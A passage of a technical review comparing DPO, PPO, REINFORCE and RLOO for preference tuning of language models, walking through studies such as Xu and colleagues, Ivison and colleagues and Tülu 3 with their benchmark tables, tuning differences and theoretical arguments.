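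Both projects showed that DPO could produce good chat models, but neither was a controlled test of DPO against PPO, because the models also had new data and, in Zephyr's case, a better base model. The main evaluations used GPT-4 as a judge, and Interconnects raised the possibility that training on GPT-4's ratings gave the models an advantage. Their success still encouraged others to use DPO. In *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford the following spring, Lambert (2024) predicted that there would be more DPO models than any other kind because the method was simple and worked with existing training software.

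### Why the leading companies still used PPO

While open models moved to DPO, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude still trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, typically PPO. In November 2023, Lambert knew of no commercial model trained with DPO and had heard of at least one company that had tried the method and decided against it.

One explanation for the companies' decision to stay with PPO is that it is better for a team with the staff and computing power to tune it. But the companies had built their systems and collected their data before DPO existed, so they had reasons to stay with PPO even if it was no better. Their choice is weak evidence for either view, because outsiders could not see what they had compared or how.

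In *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (Interconnects, December 2023), Lambert wrote that PPO had produced solid models but that its "true limits are not known due to how tricky it is to work with". He credited the progress of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and the search for good settings, and thought it was largely chance that the breakthrough models had used DPO.

Some evidence already favored PPO. The developers of Starling, an open chat model, found that online methods like PPO gave strong results with good settings, while a preliminary DPO run barely improved on their starting model. They suspected that DPO had little to add because the starting model had already received similar training on fixed data. Nvidia reported that PPO slightly outperformed DPO, but Lambert pointed out that its learning rate for DPO, 0.000009, was high. That was 18 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr, so DPO may have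 been the badly tuned method in that comparison. Lambert considered none of these results conclusive and called for "more direct comparisons with shared code and detailed parameters", which he expected to take at least another six months.

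## What happened when PPO was implemented better?

In 2024, two groups published the kind of direct comparison that Lambert had called for. In April, Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. They argued from a theorem and some data experiments that DPO has weaknesses of its own. They also improved PPO one step at a time and recorded the effect of each step, so their results show how much implementation can change a method's ranking. In June, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same preference data and tested them on a much wider range of abilities. They found a smaller and less uniform lead for PPO.

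### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues began with a plain version of PPO that trained on batches of 64 responses. They then normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch and slowly updated the reference model during training.

Advantage normalization is an extra step after GAE that subtracts the mean of the advantages from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose four tokens have advantages of 4, 5, 5 and 6 because a barely trained critic predicts too little reward everywhere. PPO would make all four tokens more likely, including the worst one. After normalization the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so PPO makes the worst token less likely and the best one more likely. The division also keeps the size of updates steady when one batch has much larger rewards than the next. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a detailed study of PPO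 training, describes this step as one of several ways to stabilize training by keeping the distribution of PPO's scores stable.

A larger batch makes each update less noisy, because the gradient is an average over the sampled responses. Going from 64 responses to 512 cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. This matters most when success is rare. If a model solves a hard programming problem 5% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts contains about three correct programs on average, and a batch of 512 contains about 26. About one in 27 of the smaller batches contains none. A larger batch also makes advantage normalization more reliable, because the mean and standard deviation come from more responses. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from feedback, reports that training became unstable when advantages were normalized within small minibatches,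 and that normalizing over the whole batch avoided this.

The moving reference model changes the KL penalty. Normally the penalty holds the policy close to the frozen SFT model, even when the policy has moved towards much better responses. Xu and colleagues instead update the reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

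With $\alpha = 0.99$, for example, the reference covers half the distance to a new policy in 69 updates. The penalty still discourages sudden changes, but the policy can gradually move far from the SFT model. This helps when the SFT model is a poor guide to the best answer. It could be risky with a learned reward model, because the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable.

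Normalization and a larger batch help PPO maximise the shared objective better, but the third change, a moving reference, replaces part of that objective. Someone who regards the frozen reference as part of PPO would say that Xu and colleagues modified the algorithm.

### From last place to first on programming problems

The clearest results come from APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B, an open model for writing code, and had it write five programs for each problem, counting the problem as solved if at least one passed the tests. They compared PPO with the SFT model and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the model on pairs made from its own new answers. These are the results on the introductory problems.

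| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| Plain PPO | 18.0% |
| PPO with advantage normalization | 38.1% |
| … and a larger batch | 42.3% |
| … and a moving reference model | 44.4% |

Plain PPO solved fewer than half as many problems as the model it started from. If Xu and colleagues had tested only plain PPO, they would have reported that DPO beat PPO by 16.2 points. With all three changes, PPO beat DPO by 10.2 points. Both comparisons used the same task, starting model and DPO result.

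Advantage normalization accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points gained. It put PPO ahead of iterative DPO, but PPO still solved slightly fewer problems than the SFT model until the batch was also made larger. Even excluding the moving reference, which could be considered a change of algorithm, plain PPO had fallen at least 24.3 points short of what PPO could do on this task. Differences between seeds could not plausibly explain a shortfall that large, but the 2.1-point gain from the moving reference might be smaller or absent in another set of runs.

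The table adds the changes in one fixed order, so each gain depends on the changes already made. The larger batch added 4.2 points when advantages were already normalized. These runs don't show what effect it would have had on plain PPO, where gradient noise may not have been the main problem.

### How plain was plain PPO?

Much of the PPO in earlier research did not resemble the plain version, so the jump from 18.0% to 44.4% should not be read as the correction of a general error in that research. In May 2023, a year before Xu and colleagues recommended normalizing advantages, *AlpacaFarm* noted that PPO code for language models already tended to do so. Its own PPO runs used batches of 512, as did those in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), which used the trlX library. TRL, the other widely used open library, also normalizes advantages, and according to *KL-Regularised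 Q-Learning* (2025), its PPO code includes a claim that this step is important.

The PPO that lost to DPO on film reviews already had more or less two of the three repairs. Rafailov and colleagues had used batches of 1,024 samples and normalized the rewards, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* suggests that rescaling rewards and rescaling advantages should have similar effects in theory. The third repair might have helped, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat the film-review experiment, so DPO's reported lead there still stands. The source of the PPO model used for the Reddit summaries is unknown, so we can't tell which repairs it lacked.

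The APPS result is better read as showing how much one missing component can hurt performance. The formula for PPO's clipped objective does not include advantage normalization, so a researcher working only from the formulas would leave it out.

### On dialogue, PPO was already ahead

Xu and colleagues also tested PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, on which Rafailov and colleagues could not get a working PPO model. They scored the responses with a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. DPO scored 0.611 and iterative DPO 0.678. Plain PPO, with a batch size of 64 and no normalization, scored 0.706. The three changes together raised PPO's score by less than 0.015.

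So PPO would have come first on this task without any of the repairs. The result probably differs from APPS because the rewards differ. A reward model gives every response a graded score, so even a small batch contains some useful comparisons. On APPS, a program mostly either passes or fails its tests, and when nearly all attempts fail, training depends on using the few successes well.

The dialogue result is the stronger evidence that PPO itself can beat DPO, because PPO won there even with a weak implementation. But reward-model scores may favour PPO because it is trained to raise such scores, and DPO may have had poor settings or data. GPT-4 also favoured PPO when it compared the models' responses directly, which makes the first explanation less likely, but that comparison covered only 100 queries. If a third of the verdicts were ties, PPO would need about 16 more wins than losses for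 its lead to exceed two standard errors, so a test of this size can confirm only a large difference.

The study's most widely quoted result comes from CodeContests, a set of harder problems taken from programming competitions. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and submits ten, and it solves the problem if any of the ten is correct. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems. The previous best result was 16.4%, from AlphaCode, a larger system with 41 billion parameters that DeepMind published in 2022. AlphaCode started from an older model with different training data, so the six-point difference does not measure how much PPO helped. The comparison with DPO is more informative because both methods started from the same CodeLlama model. Neither version of DPO came close to PPO, and Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO usually fails on tasks this hard.

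### Is a larger batch better tuning or more compute?

Normalization adds almost no computation, so the largest gain on APPS clearly came from better code. It is harder to say whether the gain from the larger batch did too. Xu and colleagues tried four batch sizes from 64 to 512 and reported that the pass rate improved by about 10%, which fits the rise from 38.1% to 42.3% if the 10% is a relative increase. They recommend a batch of at least 512 sequences.

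If two PPO runs make the same number of updates, the one with a batch size of 512 has to generate eight times as many responses as the one with 64, and generating responses is the slowest part of PPO. Its higher score then comes partly from extra compute, and a fair test would let iterative DPO generate eight times as many responses too. If both runs generate the same total number of responses, the larger batch makes one eighth as many updates and uses about the same compute. The larger batch is then simply a better setting, and a comparison that leaves it out is unfair to PPO. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the batch size alone.

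Other experiments suggest that increasing the batch size eventually brings little further benefit. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports PPO runs on mathematics problems with 8,192 and 32,768 solutions per batch. The larger batch raised accuracy from 59.06% to 60.14% when the model always chose its most likely next token, and from 56.35% to 56.39% when it sampled. At the same total batch size, several solutions to each question worked better than one solution to each of many more questions.

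"Batch size" can also mean either the number of prompts or responses in a round of sampling or the number used in one update. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a run that sampled for 512 prompts at a time and updated on 32 at a time. Its validation scores fell during training, while a run that used 64 for both stayed stable. The 512/32 run makes up to 16 updates per round of sampling, so the last updates use responses that an older version of the model wrote. Someone who followed the advice to use 512 but kept a small update size could therefore make training worse.

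### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues wanted to see whether they could make PPO work as well as the industry said it did. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert, one of the researchers on the study, recalls people telling him privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", though none of them said which tests this average covered. His group had built Tülu 2 with DPO and wanted to make sure that this choice was not holding their models back. They wrote a new PPO implementation, which took "a few short grad student weeks".

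All their main comparisons began with the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 after SFT. They used five preference datasets, including Anthropic's and UltraFeedback. On each dataset, they trained one model directly on the pairs with DPO and trained a reward model for PPO on the same pairs. Differences in the results therefore can't come from one method having better preference data. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks, which Lambert (2024), in *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, groups into factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, chat, safety and truthfulness.

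PPO led by 0.7 points on average across the five datasets. Its gains were largest in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3). It lost 2.5 points in truthfulness, and the other categories changed little. Models trained with PPO were also much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on math problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

The average lead of 0.7 combines gains and losses several times as large, so it depends on the choice of benchmarks. More coding tests would have widened the lead, and more tests of truthfulness could have removed it. A team building a coding assistant has better evidence for choosing PPO than the average suggests, but these results favour DPO for a team that mainly wants its model to avoid repeating common falsehoods.

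The gap is also close to the variation between reports of the same setup. With UltraFeedback, the PPO model averaged 62.2 in the main comparison, but the same setup scored 61.7 in an appendix that tests larger batches. This half-point difference doesn't overturn the result, because PPO's lead is an average over five datasets, which should cancel out some of the chance variation. But it's large enough that the ranking on any single dataset deserves little weight when the gap is around a point.

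### How much tuning did each side get?

Ivison and colleagues used the DPO recipe from Tülu 2, including its β of 0.1 and three passes over the data. That recipe drew on a search the Zephyr team had run on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets in the comparison. For PPO, Ivison and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a KL coefficient of 0.05 in the standard runs, and a batch size of 64 responses. PPO outperformed DPO with this batch size, which Xu and colleagues had found too small for programming. This fits the dialogue result, since these datasets also consist mostly of conversations and a learned reward model scored every response.

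The effort was still uneven, which win rates and averages do not show. The researchers used a DPO recipe that others had settled earlier, but they wrote new code for PPO and looked for ways to improve it. After the main comparison, they tried a reward model with 70 billion parameters and added more prompts on mathematics and coding. Neither reliably improved overall performance, although the larger reward model helped with mathematics. These attempts came after the 0.7-point result, so they did not inflate it. But they show that the group was looking for gains from PPO, and DPO did not get an equally long search for a better loss or better settings.

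In his July 2024 talk on the study, Lambert summarized the outcome as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". The comparison tested which complete method did better on the same data, so it can't show whether the separate reward model, the fresh responses or the form of the update was responsible.

### Better data made a bigger difference

Interconnects reports the gains at each step toward the group's best model. DPO on Anthropic's data raised the SFT model's average score by 1.3 points. Replacing that data with UltraFeedback added 2.9 points, and replacing DPO with PPO on UltraFeedback added another 1.2. Changing the dataset therefore raised the score more than twice as much as changing the algorithm, even though PPO did better than its average on UltraFeedback. The difference could be larger in single categories, and Ivison and colleagues report that high-quality preference data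 improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

The exact ratio depends on which two datasets are compared. Anthropic's data is known to be noisy, so the gain from switching to a good dataset is bound to look large. Still, a group that trained DPO on UltraFeedback and PPO on Anthropic's data would probably have found that DPO did better, even though PPO did better on average when both were trained on the same dataset.

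### The lead did not carry over to the next model

The same institute compared the methods again for its next family of models, *Tülu 3* (2024), which was based on Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. The developers first tried several algorithms on an early SFT model, with UltraFeedback as the training data. They took the PPO settings from the study by Ivison and colleagues. The other methods were DPO, a variant called SimPO that needs no reference model, and length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-probability in the DPO loss by the response's length so that long responses have no built-in advantage.

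| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO scored highest, but the developers tried six settings for it and only two for PPO. Its scores varied by 10.5 points across those settings, 15 times PPO's average lead in the earlier study. Training for one pass over the data instead of three, with everything else the same, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. If the developers had tried only two of the six settings, chosen at random, the better one would have scored 56.1 on average, and the lead over PPO would have been about 0.6 points instead of 1.8. Length-normalized DPO may well be better than PPO here, but most of its lead could come from the extra settings.

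Later in development, they compared PPO with DPO more carefully, using the same prompts for both. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. They varied PPO's KL coefficient and learning-rate warm-up, but trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. They call this a "non-tuned setup" and say that more tuning or compute might well have improved PPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about four hours on one. Because one PPO run used as much machine time as 14 DPO runs, they used DPO for most of their preference tuning and kept PPO mainly for problems with checkable answers.

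The change of base model may have contributed to the reversal. Interconnects had already reported in June 2024 that PPO was less successful when the group moved it from Llama 2 to other models. The PPO settings came from the Llama 2 study and may not have suited Llama 3.1. PPO may also have less to offer a stronger starting model. The *Tülu 3* runs can't separate these explanations, because PPO kept its old settings while length-normalized DPO got new ones.

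The institute still chose length-normalized DPO for preference tuning in *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers tried different learning rates and amounts of data, and found that more training helped up to a point that depended on the task and then hurt.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), a recent comparison on smaller models, also doesn't settle whether PPO or DPO is better. It averages scores over eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, writing and role-play. PPO beat DPO by 4.94 to 4.70 on SmolLM-3B and lost by 6.23 to 6.45 on Llama-3.2-3B. On a third, stronger model, DPO scored 7.39 and PPO 7.37. Another method, ORPO, scored 4.70 on SmolLM-3B but only 2.12 on Llama-3.2-3B, where the untrained starting model scored 6.33. A drop that large looks more like a failed run or an unsuitable setting than a property of the algorithm. The gaps between PPO and DPO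 are about a twentieth as large, and a slightly bad setting for either method would be enough to produce them.

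## Was DPO then the neglected side?

Xu and colleagues did tune DPO. They tried several batch sizes and reported the best. On dialogue, they also tried three values of β, which gave reward-model scores between 0.597 and 0.611, all far below PPO's 0.718. They list only one learning rate for DPO, twice the one that had worked for Zephyr. Their experiments also show that DPO's results depended heavily on the data and the starting model.

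### Safety scores that depended on the data

The clearest case is SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each question has two answers, with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues combined the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Before any preference training, this model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. Helpfulness is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset, so zero means as helpful as Beaver.

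| Training data and starting model | DPO: safe | DPO: helpful | PPO: safe | PPO: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| All pairs, model also fine-tuned on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |
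| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | – | – |

In the second row, DPO starts from a model whose answers are closer to those in the pairs. The third row removes pairs in which even the preferred answer is unsafe. The fourth removes the pairs that had taught the model to be helpful, so safety rises and helpfulness falls. For iterative DPO, a learned reward model labelled new answers from the model being trained.

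DPO's safety rate therefore varied by 44.5 points without any change to its loss. A researcher who had run only the first version would have concluded that DPO barely works on this task. PPO was safer and more helpful than DPO from either starting model and much less sensitive to which one was used, which is a practical advantage.

The effect of filtering is less one-sided. With both kinds of pair removed, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO and much less helpful. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only about safety, so PPO often refused to answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the filtered PPO runs appear to have started from the Alpaca model and the filtered DPO runs from the safer one.

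In their main results, Xu and colleagues compared DPO trained on the doubly filtered pairs with PPO trained on all of them. This choice gave DPO a high safety rate but lowered its helpfulness. DPO trained with only the unsafe pairs removed scored 2.46 for helpfulness, above PPO's 1.69 in the main results, but was safe only 80.8% of the time. No version of DPO matched PPO on both measures.

### Can DPO reach solutions that PPO cannot?

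Xu and colleagues argue that this sensitivity comes from the DPO loss itself. Their theorem compares two sets of policies. One contains every policy PPO could produce by fitting a reward model to the preference data as well as possible and then fully optimising the shared objective. The other contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. They conclude that DPO's set contains all of PPO's policies and some others.

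The first half of the proof reuses DPO's derivation. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss, so a policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

The second half is a counterexample with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
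|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference model gives these two responses the same probability, so it cancels out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that chooses $y_3$ 90% of the time can therefore have zero loss, although nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. PPO can't produce this policy because its solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

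The counterexample depends on that zero probability, but language models normally give every response some probability, however small. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 instead. The data don't limit the reward for $y_3$, so a reward model can fit the comparison perfectly while scoring $y_2$ far below the others and $y_3$ 0.37 points above $y_1$. With β at 0.1, PPO's solution for that reward is about 0.1, 0 and 0.9, the same policy that PPO supposedly could not produce. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the two methods have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

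The theorem also covers every policy that minimises the loss, whether or not training would reach it. Training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps. If each response had its own adjustable score, the DPO gradient would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount, and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. If the three probabilities started at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, that of $y_3$ would fall to about 0.03 once the other two scores had each moved by 2. It would then keep falling towards zero, so DPO would end up with PPO's original solution.

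In real models, however, responses share parameters, so a step that changes $y_1$ and $y_2$ can also change $y_3$. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was absent from the data. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on one pair barely affects unrelated responses but makes similar ones more likely. With many pairs, these side effects interfere, and even a preferred response can become less likely.

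In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced large effects of this kind in language models. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. The loss still fell, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. When two responses are similar, pushing towards one and away from the other cancels much of what they have in common, and the remaining push can favour something quite different. In a larger experiment, training a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented the drop.

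Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show where this can lead using a simpler model, a policy that ignores word order. If it learns to prefer "good clear summary" to "good long summary", only the scores for "clear" and "long" change, and it moves towards writing "clear clear clear". They also show that, when no response is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, a larger β can slow the approach to such a solution but can't prevent it. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that stopping early limits the damage in practice.

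So DPO can reach bad solutions in practice, but whether it does depends partly on which preference pairs the experimenter chooses and when they stop training. The theorem therefore identifies a risk of DPO but doesn't show that a carefully run DPO would be worse than PPO.

### A pass rate of zero

The same risk may explain DPO's score of 0.0% on CodeContests, the harder set of programming problems. The SFT model it started from had solved 15.2% of the test problems. Xu and colleagues built DPO's pairs from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. After one pass over these pairs, the model wrote a lot of meaningless code and solved no problems, even with 1,000 attempts at each.

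A correct and an incorrect program for the same problem can be nearly identical, and Razin and colleagues saw preferred responses lose probability when the preferred and rejected responses were similar. This is a plausible explanation, but Xu and colleagues do not report the probabilities that would confirm it.

Whatever the cause, DPO's 0.0% doesn't measure how well it can do on this task. The SFT model that DPO started from scored 10.3% on the validation problems, which are separate from the test problems. Xu and colleagues trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They limited DPO to one epoch on programming tasks because it was making the model worse, and they don't mention choosing a checkpoint in the same way. If they had included the starting model among the candidates for DPO, PPO's lead on the test problems would probably have been about 7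 points or less, instead of 22.4.

Another experiment also suggests that the run's failure was partly avoidable. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the original 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, but 12.8% when it started from a version fine-tuned on the task. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points. The zero on CodeContests is therefore good evidence that DPO breaks down more easily than PPO, but we can't infer much from it about how much their performance differs when both work.

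### Effort and information

On CodeContests, PPO's model got feedback on its own programs, an advantage that better tuning would not have given DPO. Test cases showed which programs worked, so if the model kept making a particular mistake, the tests could penalise it. DPO learned from a fixed collection of other people's programs, which might not contain that mistake. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly points out that if good responses are absent from the comparisons, nothing in the DPO loss directly makes them more likely.

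PPO can therefore win because it has better information, even if DPO was not neglected and PPO's loss is no better. This would be a real advantage of the complete method, but DPO could share it by training on new samples.

PPO's advantage is harder to explain on tasks that depend on human preferences. Its new responses get their scores from a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO uses, and no person judges them. Swamy and colleagues point out that this procedure can't create new information about human preferences and may lose some. On programming tasks, by contrast, each run of the test cases adds new information.

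Iterative DPO reduces the difference in information between DPO and PPO. On APPS, Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs per problem and used the test cases to label them. When none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset. With the largest model, PPO still scored 10.2 points higher on the introductory problems. But iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at all three sizes, and at 7 billion parameters the score fell from 30.0% to 20.9%. PPO didn't improve on the SFT model at that size either, scoring 29.4%. Iterative DPO's low scores may therefore again reflect poor settings or training for too long.

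### What happens when DPO gets fresh samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how recently the responses used in DPO were generated. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses before training. In online DPO, the current model writes new ones at every step. Semi-online DPO waits a few steps between updates to the model that writes the responses. The researchers also ran an online version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

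All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set of models was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and another on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, with a reward model scoring the responses. The table gives the first set's accuracy on Math500 and the second set's scores on two instruction-following tests judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
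|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on mathematics and 23.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. Both had access to the same answer checker or reward model, so the difference came mainly from judging the model's current responses instead of its old ones. On instruction following, the listed settings were identical for all three versions of DPO. On mathematics, the online version also updated its reference model, which may account for part of its advantage.

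The difference between online DPO and GRPO was much smaller and changed direction between tests. The 0.6-point gap on Math500 means little, because the standard errors are above one point and reflect repeated sampling, not repeated training. Tuning could also have changed the result. GRPO scored 58.1 with eight responses per problem but 55.7 with four. A researcher who had tried only four would have reported a three-point lead for online DPO.

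Online DPO also needed careful tuning; DPO's reputation for needing little comes from the offline version. Training sometimes diverged suddenly, and changing an optimiser setting reduced this. On mathematics, responses could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed. On instruction following, updating the sampling model only once every 100 steps was too unstable.

Swamy and colleagues give stronger evidence that the gap between offline and online training is not just a matter of effort. They used DPO for both, on summaries of Reddit posts, and spent a long time tuning the offline version, which scored well above earlier published results. They then trained the online version with the same settings and for the same number of steps. Because they had chosen the settings for offline training, these probably favoured the offline version if they favoured either. For online training,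 the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original human preferences picked the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate was still 10 to 12 points higher across datasets of different sizes, in results covering three seeds.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why this works without new human judgments. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make training easier. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn to judge summaries from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly.

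If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another test, ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, replaced human preferences, so that judging required knowing the human-written summary. Online training then gave no improvement. The same result could occur if there were little room to improve, but on ROUGE-L another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out all others.

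### When theory favours each method

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out how reward-based RLHF and DPO should compare when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited to represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so neither effort nor luck can affect the result. If both models are flexible enough, the two methods do equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases DPO does worse even with online sampling. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited in the same way, offline DPO matches RLHF, and online DPO can do better than either.

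*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of a limit that tuning can't remove. Even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, DPO can learn the wrong preference among three responses, depending on how often people compared each pair.

Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model may have another advantage when data is limited. In a task with responses of two tokens, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The error in the learned reward shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and $d/n$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. But this rate requires a training method designed to find a reward that depends on few features, which ordinary reward-model training is not.

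Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model broadly matched the theory. The theory is harder to apply to earlier studies. They suggest that DPO beat PPO on film reviews because PPO's reward model was weak, but DPO also beat PPO-GT, which used the true reward.

### How much of PPO's lead remains

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training DPO on fresh samples removed some of PPO's lead. On dialogue, this iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the gap in reward-model score. In a small direct comparison judged by GPT-4, PPO beat offline DPO by 42 to 30 and iterative DPO by 36 to 28, but neither margin is large enough to exclude chance. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO caught up in safety but remained much less helpful. On programming problems, PPO kept a large lead, but the versions of DPO it beat had made their starting models worse.

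The best-supported part of PPO's lead comes from training on the model's current responses, which DPO can also do. There is less evidence that PPO's loss adds anything beyond that. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO did about as well as GRPO, so DPO is unlikely to fail generally on tasks with checkable answers. But GRPO, unlike PPO, has no critic, so these experiments don't show whether a well-implemented PPO would have beaten both.

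## Did removing the critic improve RLHF, or was PPO set up badly?

In early 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO is poorly suited to RLHF. REINFORCE and RLOO, which have no critic, beat it in all three of their comparisons, and RLOO's largest lead was 32.1 points. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the critic but relies on it less, and it did almost as well as REINFORCE. This makes it less clear that PPO did worse because it has a critic.

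### The case against PPO

Researchers developed PPO on simulated robots and games, where training starts from a network that acts more or less at random. Gradients are noisy, and one bad update can ruin the policy. PPO's critic and clipping guard against these problems. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a language model needs neither protection, because SFT has already made it good at the task. They found that after the first token of a response, a Llama model gave about 60% of the probability at each step to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They reason that with so few realistic choices, the gradients should have little noise to remove.

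They checked the argument by changing PPO's settings on the dialogue task. The reward during training rose each time they increased λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Turning off clipping did no harm and may have helped slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

With λ set to 1 and both clipping and the probability ratio removed, PPO becomes the paper's "vanilla policy gradient" method. This method still trains a critic, but uses its prediction only as a reward baseline. The paper's version of REINFORCE replaces the critic with a moving average of past rewards, which it subtracts from the current reward, and treats the whole response as one action.

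### What separates PPO from REINFORCE

For the main comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. For each method that samples during training, they kept the checkpoint with the highest test reward. GPT-4 then judged the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries or the dataset's preferred answers. The table gives the win rates in percent.

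| Method | Critic | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | no | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

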